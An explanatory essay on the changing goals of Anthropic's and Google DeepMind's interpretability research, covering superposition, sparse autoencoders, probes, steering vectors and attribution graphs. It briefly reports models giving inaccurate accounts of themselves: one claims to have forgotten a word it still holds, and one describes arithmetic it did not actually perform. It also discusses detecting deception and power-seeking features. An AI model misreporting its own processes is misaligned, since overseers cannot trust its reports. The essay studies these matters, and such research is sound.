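# How Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set and changed the goals of their interpretability research

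## What interpretability teams study and the terms their plans use

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes, and usually nobody knows, the procedure that a trained model carries out. Developers design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that works from a network's internal parts and the computations they perform. Two of its best-known teams are at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both teams first aimed for ambitious reverse engineering, which means explaining all, or nearly all, of what a network computes. Both have since turned to work closer to present safety problems, Google DeepMind's team in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

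*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from both companies, describes three steps for reverse engineering a network. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, for example by checking whether it predicts what the network does on new inputs. Many of the terms in the teams' plans arose because the right parts are hard to find.

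### Activations, neurons and features

Suppose a chatbot receives this message: "I'm locked out of my house. How do I open the back door without a key?" A burglar might ask the same question without the first sentence. A company that wants to detect harmful requests has to tell the two apart, and it could do so by looking inside the model as well as at the text.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers a layer computes are its activations. A neuron is a unit in a layer that produces one of these numbers, and researchers say it "fires" when its number is high. A list of a thousand activations can also be treated as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions, and what follows relies on this geometric picture.

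A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally. "This text is about getting into a building" could be one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. If several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature, and Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

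Interpretation would be easier if every neuron represented a single feature, and some do. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they could rebuild the curve detector by setting its weights by hand. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated images to make this neuron fire as strongly as possible, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it wasn't responding to some subtle resemblance between cats and cars.

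Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it has more than one meaning. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reverse engineering because researchers can't examine the relations between their meanings separately. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations.

### The superposition hypothesis

According to the superposition hypothesis, training produces neurons like that because a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these almost perpendicular directions can store more features, but it also has interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly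 active too.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can do this. They made artificial data with n features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the n values, x, into a smaller set of m values, h = Wx, and then estimated x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

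Anthropic's paper "Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two. A version without the ReLU never stored more than two, however rare the features were.

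A network can store two features in one number with little loss if both are rarely active. Suppose it stores the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers both values perfectly, because the ReLU turns the second feature's reading of −0.8 into zero. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active in only one input in 400. When Elhage and colleagues made features rarer, they saw these opposite pairs first and then more elaborate geometric arrangements.

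This was a demonstration in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition either, since they can arise without it. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, two features are at right angles to each other but lie diagonally across two neurons, so each neuron responds to both. Still, superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons and guided research for years. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron.

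### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. The tool both teams worked on most is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a smaller, separate network that rewrites the activations of the network being studied as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list f, which holds one value for every entry in the dictionary. Each value is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus an offset, passed through a ReLU, so that most come out as zero. The dictionary holds a direction for each entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its value in f and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction, x̂. Training then adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, over a great many activations, to make this loss small:

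L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the values in f multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x well by mixing hundreds of entries, none of which would mean anything alone. Training also has to hold the dictionary directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the values in f tiny and the directions long.

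In this invented example, which is far smaller than any real one, a layer has three activations. For the message from the locked-out resident, they are x = (2, 3, 0.5). The dictionary has four entries. The encoder is simplified to keep the arithmetic short. It measures how much x overlaps with each entry's direction, subtracts 0.2 and sets negative results to zero.

| Dictionary entry | Direction | Overlap with x | Value in f |
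|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for instructions | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Getting into a building | (0, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Cookery | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −3.6 | 0 |
| News report | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |

The message is not a news report, so the overlap of 0.2 on the last row is interference, which the subtraction removes. The decoder gives x̂ = 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.8 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.8, 2.8, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.33. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × (1.8 + 2.8) = 1.84, and the loss is 0.33 + 1.84 = 2.17.

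The penalty causes some error in the copy. The values 2 and 3 would have copied the first two numbers exactly, but the loss would have been higher, at 2.25 (0.25 for the error plus 2.00 for the penalty).

After training, a person or another model writes the labels in the left-hand column by looking at the texts on which each entry is active and guessing what they share. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this procedure often produces a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction, so a label is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

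### What the reconstruction error leaves unexplained

Of the 0.33 in the example, 0.08 comes from the shrinking that the penalty causes and is fairly harmless. The other 0.25 comes from the third activation, which no dictionary entry covers. Suppose the model uses that activation to represent the fact that the speaker lives in the house. Then the reconstruction has lost the only fact that distinguishes the resident from the burglar, and nobody could tell this from the figure of 0.33. In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

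Sharkey and colleagues cite work that could predict much of the residue from the original activation with a simple linear formula, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some kinds of structure. Researchers sometimes carry the residue along in "error nodes" so that the rest of the model runs as before, but these nodes only hold what the dictionary failed to explain.

One way to measure the loss is to replace x with x̂ in the model and see how much worse the model performs. When researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but this only helps up to a point, because an autoencoder with a separate entry for every input would copy each input without explaining it.

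Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, then asked in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) what a lower but nonzero error in its own work showed. The alternative to measuring this error is to test a method on a downstream task, a practical job such as detecting harmful requests, where success is defined independently of the method.

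### Circuits, probes, steering vectors and chains of thought

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues traced one in which features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars. In the chatbot, "asks for instructions" and "getting into a building" might both increase the activation of a later feature, "harmful request", while "speaker lives there" decreases it. "Harmful request" might then make a refusal more likely. To explain a refusal this way, researchers would have to find those connections and then alter one of the features to see whether the answer changes.

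A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property. To detect harmful messages, for example, they collect messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and fit a weight to each number. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, −10), the offset is −1, and a positive score means "harmful". The resident's message scores 2 + 3 − 5 − 1 = −1, so the probe classifies it as harmless. The burglar's message, with a zero in third place, scores 4, so the probe classifies it as harmful. The autoencoder's copy of the resident's message scores 3.6, which is a false alarm. A probe takes little compute, but it detects only the property it was trained to detect. It also shows only a correlation, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds in the activations.

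A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change what it does. They often compute one by subtracting the average activations over harmless messages from the average over harmful ones. If adding this vector makes a chatbot refuse to help a locked-out resident, and subtracting it makes the chatbot help a burglar, the direction has a causal role in refusals. This is stronger evidence of causation than a probe provides, but a large change to the activations can put the model into a state it would never reach in ordinary use.

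Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all need either a trained dictionary or labelled examples before anyone can use them.

The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It might include, for the message above, the line "the user says this is their own house, so I can help". Anyone can read it, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Reading it is a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while probes, steering vectors and autoencoders are white-box methods, which use the model's internals. The plans have changed in large part because of the question of how far developers can keep relying on black-box methods.

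### The teams and the standing of their plans

Chris Olah leads Anthropic's team. Olah was at OpenAI when *Zoom In* came out and had moved to Anthropic by the time of *Toy Models of Superposition*. A colleague, Jack Lindsey, wrote the team's latest statement of direction, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3. It describes the old agenda of fully understanding networks and the shift toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team and is the first of eight authors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

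Anthropic's team publishes both long papers and less formal material on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Some of this material is labelled as informal, such as the note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025). The periodic *Circuits Updates* open with a request to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". This request appears in the October issue by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) and the June issue, in which Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new variety of sparse autoencoder. The best-known date in Anthropic's plans comes from a 2025 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which set a goal for 2027. Because Amodei runs the company, the essay is a good guide to where money will go, but it is not a research paper.

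Google DeepMind's team posts its progress updates and strategy on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where other researchers reply, including some who oppose the whole approach. The strategy post is partly advice to outsiders, and it leaves open the possibility that more ambitious goals could work with time and investment. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda introduced the post as an account of how the team was "currently thinking".

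None of this binds anyone the way a company commitment might. Anthropic publishes something closer to a commitment for its safety work as a whole. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic set a goal for internal testing of its safeguards in February 2026 and completed it that October. The goal had a target date of January 1, 2027, and the company had stated "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic can revise even these goals, but it keeps the old versions public so that outsiders can see what changed.

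## Anthropic's 2022–2023 plan to reverse engineer whole models

In "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", a section of *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues explained why a method for listing all of a network's features would matter for safety. Olah made this idea part of a longer plan in *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), largely by quoting the team's earlier papers. Researchers would first verify small circuits, then find a way to undo superposition, which would give them a complete list of a model's features. With that list, they could try to show that a model will never do some particular thing, such as lie. Olah called nearly everything in the essay speculative.

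In the February 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared reverse engineering a neural network to recovering a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs. Features correspond to the program's variables, and the weights, the numbers that connect features, correspond to its code. Olah guessed that understanding any interesting network would be harder than understanding the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. That would make the work extremely difficult, but Olah objected to people who treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible.

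### Why the plan started with small circuits

Olah thought top-down searches, such as looking for lying inside a model, mislead people because a network contains a lot of computation that correlates with any plausible guess.

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reliably contain a dog-head detector. The layers just before it have separate features for snouts, fur and eyes, and a weighted sum of those features predicts a dog's head very well. If researchers looking for a dog-head detector train a linear probe on one of these earlier layers, they will seem to have found one, even though the layer only has features for the parts.

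The mistake matters when researchers want to predict how the network will respond to an unusual picture. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which suppress each other before the network combines them. A cruder network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A probe could score well on ordinary photographs with either network.

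Superposition makes this worse. Researchers might try to detect deception by recording a model's activations on examples of it, then flagging new activations that point in a similar direction. Elhage and colleagues warned that unrelated features can overlap with that direction, so a flagged activation may have nothing to do with deception.

Circuits are small enough to check thoroughly. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, and for the smallest circuits they can work this out mathematically. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. For example, they drew artificial curves to see which ones made each neuron fire, and they checked that later features used the detectors for things with curves, such as circles and spirals.

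Olah didn't want researchers to work at this level forever. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms and programmers rarely write in machine instructions, but both can, with effort, return to that level when somebody doubts a claim. Interpretability researchers would be able to fall back on verified circuits in the same way. The drawback is that a statement about a circuit covers very little of what a model does, and in the talk Olah conceded that the circuits worked out so far were tiny.

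### From a list of features to a claim about all behaviour

The claim that Olah most wanted to be able to make has this form:

*For every situation s that the model could be in, the model does not deliberately do X in s.*

Developers normally measure a model's average failure rate on a sample of test inputs instead. If a model tells no lies in 10,000 test conversations, they can be about 95% confident that it lies in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations of the same kind. It could therefore still lie in up to 300,000 of a billion conversations. This limit doesn't apply if real conversations differ from the test conversations. The word "deliberately" makes the claim somewhat easier to establish because it excludes honest mistakes, though Olah had no idea how to define the word formally.

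Nobody can check every situation or every possible combination of activations. If each of a thousand activations could only be high or low, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations. A list of features would be far shorter, even with many millions of entries. If features are the units of the network's computation, the model uses features on that list in every situation. Olah therefore hoped to replace "for every situation" with "for every feature" and show that no feature takes part in deliberately doing X.

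A model needs a feature for deception to recognise a fraudulent email, so researchers can't rely on showing that it has none. Elhage and colleagues instead suggested the subtler claim that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. The plan therefore requires identifying the model's circuits as well as listing its features.

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers enumerate all the features. They saw a few ways to get one:

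- **Build models without superposition.** In the toy networks this was easy. A penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition, but the networks then performed worse. Large models probably benefit a great deal from superposition, so the cost could be high.
- **Take an ordinary model and find its feature directions afterwards.** This leaves performance alone, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues imagined a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the set of neurons, learned from billions of pieces of text.
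- **Combine the two**, by training a model with less superposition so that its features are easier to find.

The second approach led to sparse autoencoders, which have given researchers many features but no complete list for any large model. Superposition set in abruptly in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, so it was entirely absent under some conditions, and they hoped the same might be true of real networks.

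Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised this strategy, which had become known as enumerative safety. One objection is that a feature that responds to pictures of guns could mean that the system is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a dangerous object. The move from features to circuits partly answers this. The other objection is harder to answer. A system can deceive people even if no single part of it is dangerous, because the danger comes from how the parts combine with each other and with the outside world. For instance, a model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those features would make the assistant worse.

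This is a serious problem for the argument because a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and there are even more combinations of three or more. The list of features lets researchers avoid one impossibly large search, but they may face another unless they know which circuits to look at.

### How the plan was supposed to scale

Olah had a similar worry that there might be too many features to understand, but in the talk was more optimistic about this than about superposition. The essay gives several reasons for this optimism.

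Features come in families. InceptionV1, for example, has a set of curve detectors at different angles. The weights that build each detector rotate with its angle, so a researcher who understands one more or less understands them all. Anthropic's team had also seen neurons in language models that seemed to respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language. If 1,000 fragments each had a feature in 50 languages, a single description with two variables, fragment and language, would cover all 50,000 features.

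There may also be larger structures, which Olah compared to organs in anatomy. Some image networks have separate branches, and similar neurons tend to collect in the same branch. In a small experiment on networks without branches, researchers found the same grouping in the strengths of the connections. The grouping fades in the later layers of image models, and Olah hadn't seen it in language models. His explanation was that a network has the least interference when it overlaps unrelated features, which would break up any grouping of related ones. If that is right, the evidence for larger structures came mostly from networks where superposition was mildest.

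Another reason for optimism was universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features. If it holds, work on one model carries over to the next. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, along with detectors for places where fine detail meets a smoother area. They imagined something like a periodic table of visual features. If universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. Features that seem to match across networks may also be different, since a fur detector in one network might correlate closely with a dog-body detector in another.

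Olah also hoped that findings about small parts would explain the behaviour of whole models, and induction heads were one good example. An induction head is a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. Many form at about the same time during training, causing a sudden improvement that is visible as a bump in the curve tracking the model's errors. Charbel-Raphaël replied that developers could have discovered this improvement just by testing the model's behaviour. That's true, but such tests would not have revealed its cause.

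In the essay's outline, Olah proposed automation as a way to extend interpretability to large models "if all else fails". OpenAI had just shown that a language model could write explanations of another model's neurons. Automation would still require a solution to superposition, but AI was improving exponentially, and interpretability might need to use it to keep up.

Olah nevertheless preferred analysis by humans, partly as a matter of taste. Many mathematicians are similarly dissatisfied with the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, because the proof is too long for a person to follow. Olah's more important reason was that developers who use an AI system to check whether AI systems are safe need some reason to trust the checker. There are probably ways around this, but Olah expected many of them to make interpretability fail in the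 same circumstances as other safety methods, which would make it much less useful as a second check. Olah was happier with a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts, and said the team would gladly accept full automation if that proved to be the best path.

### If the list has gaps or the explanations are approximate

A claim about every feature fails if one relevant feature is missing, so incompleteness is much more damaging here than in most of science, where a theory that covers 99% of cases is very good.

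The missing features are also likely to be disproportionately rare ones, because a sparse autoencoder learns whatever reduces its average error, and a feature that is almost never active barely affects that average. Olah guessed in the talk that the name "Chris Olah" might make up one in a hundred million pieces of text, or one in a billion, yet many language models know who he is. A feature that made a model behave differently in some equally rare circumstance could easily be missing from the list, which was one of Olah's stated fears. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that some rare image of another kind also made those neurons fire.

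The lack of a settled definition of a feature also makes it hard to know when a list of features is complete. Olah's best definition in the talk was "a fundamental unit of the neural network's computation", which doesn't provide a test for whether something is a feature.

An incomplete list of features is still useful for finding problems. Researchers learn something from finding a feature involved in lying, even if they've missed many others. But failing to find one doesn't show that the model will never lie.

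Approximate explanations cause a different problem. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured it in a network small enough for mathematical proof. The researchers trained 151 tiny networks, similar in design to language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that each network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to.

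They then used this explanation to prove that the accuracy was at least a certain figure. A proof can test all 16.8 million possible inputs, but this takes a lot of computation and would be infeasible for a large model. It can instead use the explanation to take shortcuts, but then it must assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
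|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into three paths and checks each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses the explanation more fully | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because small unexplained errors, which mostly do no harm in practice, could in principle combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy hardly changed, but a proof still has to account for that part. One short proof that handled the leftover errors more crudely guaranteed an accuracy of about 0.0003%, while random guessing would be right 1 time in 64.

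These results partly supported the plan, since more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But the networks had only one layer, and worst-case errors can grow quickly as more components are involved. The proofs also concerned average accuracy, which is easier to guarantee than that a model will never do something. Researchers could avoid the collapse by assuming that the unexplained parts will keep behaving as they usually do, but they would then be relying on typical cases again, which Olah wanted to avoid.

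Explanations of real networks fell far short of this standard. One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* estimated that the work on curve detectors, among the most careful in the field, accounted for about half of the performance it set out to explain.

### Olah's odds and the case for curiosity

Olah wrote in the essay that the plan had "a significant chance of not working" and called the step from a list of features to a safety claim vague and highly speculative. In the talk, Olah said that interpretability could do other valuable things without solving superposition, but would "surrender a great deal".

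Besides caring about safety, Olah found neural networks beautiful in the way that living things are, and thought they would be worth studying even if AI posed fewer dangers. Researchers had not yet agreed on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results, and Olah expected them to learn more at that stage by following their own tastes than by working backward from safety goals. For example, researchers came across detectors for places where fine detail meets a smoother area without looking for them. The detectors baffled them at first, but turned out to be a simple way of finding the edges of objects against a blurred background. Someone working from a list of expected features would probably have overlooked them.

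Charbel-Raphaël thought the essay's section on beauty offered little beyond a hope of lucky discoveries. Richard Ngo, who also writes on AI safety, replied that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that people in the field spend too much time reasoning back from the outcomes they want. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this would justify almost any research. That seems right, though the history of electricity is still a reason to fund some curious people. It isn't evidence about whether a complete list of features is attainable. Charbel-Raphaël later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering by the time of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

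## What Anthropic's attempt produced, 2023–2025

Elhage and colleagues had hoped that training models without superposition might be one way to get a list of features. By October 2023, Anthropic's team had given up on this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons still had several meanings.

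Training reduces a model's loss, so it can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty for A, but must split its probability equally among three words for the other kinds. Its average loss is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

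The team therefore concentrated on extracting features from ordinary models with sparse autoencoders, and started with a very small one.

### A model with one layer

Language models are usually transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between words, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each word. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers looked most closely at one with 4,096.

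One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data are Arabic, but Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at its maximum, the model produced Arabic text. They could not have found the feature by looking at single neurons, because the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, and its dictionary contained a very similar feature. This gives some support to Olah's hope that different networks learn the same features.

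Bricken and colleagues had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To find out whether it was typical, one of them scored a wider sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. Most of the interpretable features it found responded to just one token, so the richer features in the original seem to come from what the model had learned and not just from patterns in the text.

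The team was least sure how much of the neuron block these features explained. Replacing the block's activations with the autoencoder's copy harmed the model's predictions only 21% as much as deleting the block did, so the features preserved 79% of the block's contribution. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues advised taking these high figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each additional percentage point would need more features than the last. The figures also include features that nobody understands, because the calculation depends only on how well the copy works.

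### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from a single point halfway through it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

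The best-known feature activates on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about itself, the model said it was the bridge.

The researchers ran more varied tests on a feature for errors in code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When they forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it well below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error.

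Some features were more relevant to safety. In one test, a user told the model to forget a word, and the model replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't do that. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. They also found features for deception, secrecy and seeking power, but warned that a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies.

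Templeton and colleagues also built simple probes and steering vectors from the same few examples they had used to find some of the features. In most cases these failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the features succeeded. But the team had used very few examples for a probe, and they did not establish whether features would keep their advantage in practice. Google DeepMind's team later tested this.

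### Concepts with no feature in the dictionary

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a feature representing each borough by giving the model the borough's name and checking what the five most active features represented. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

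Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements, for example, almost always had one, and rare elements usually didn't. The team found the same pattern for cities, animals and foods, and drew from it the rule of thumb that a dictionary with N working features is more likely than not to include a concept that makes up at least one in N tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features, so the dictionary would probably have missed most concepts rarer than one token in 12 million.

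To find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, researchers would need about a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many as they had. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues expected the data needed to grow in proportion to the number of features. With 80 times as many features and 80 times as much data, training would take about 6,400 times as much compute and cover only one point in the model.

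Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though they had no estimate of the total. Finding the rest with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had taken, so they concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

Even when a feature is missing, the autoencoder's copy may still contain the information. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But this doesn't help the original plan much, because someone checking the list for a dangerous concept would have to think of the right combination.

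Some of the extra features in bigger dictionaries were for new concepts, such as earthquakes, but others subdivided old ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It isn't obvious which number is right, so it's even harder to say what a complete list would contain.

### From features to attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a method for following the connections between features. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

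The method uses transcoders. An autoencoder copies the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder takes what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the block's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neuron block and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature values at layer k, the predicted output of the block at layer l is:

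ŷₗ = D(1, l)a₁ + D(2, l)a₂ + … + D(l, l)aₗ

Each D holds the directions that the features at one layer add to the output at another. As with an autoencoder, training makes the predictions accurate while penalising the use of many features.

The researchers then replace all of the model's neuron blocks with these predictions and call the result the replacement model. It still uses the original model's attention, so it would leave part of the computation unexplained even if the predictions were perfect.

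In a test on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The result doesn't necessarily apply to Haiku, where the transcoder was less accurate. Its average error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder, even though it used 235 features per token instead of 88.

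The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, so the researchers correct it before they study a prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and use error nodes to add back whatever each prediction missed. They also reuse that run's attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on the others. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original because it is built to, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

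With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. It is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. In this invented example, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives four inputs:

| Source | Activation × connection | Contribution |
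|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | unexplained | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 3.0. Researchers can trace the first three further back, to whatever activated those features, but not the error.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. The finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to change the features in the original and check whether the effects match the graph.

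### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both a two-step route and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin".

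The researchers tested the two-step route by suppressing groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

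This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. The step also doesn't seem to be unique to Haiku. According to *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating the analysis of these graphs, other researchers have found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with public weights. Anthropic had released software for making the graphs on such models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which describes the graphs as only a partial view of a model's steps.

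In a more surprising example, Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the next line. When the researchers activated a feature for a chosen final word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Haiku hadn't planned the word or the transcoder had missed the features, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

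In another case, Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the answer and working out its last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one, so they could not have learned the real procedure from its explanation.

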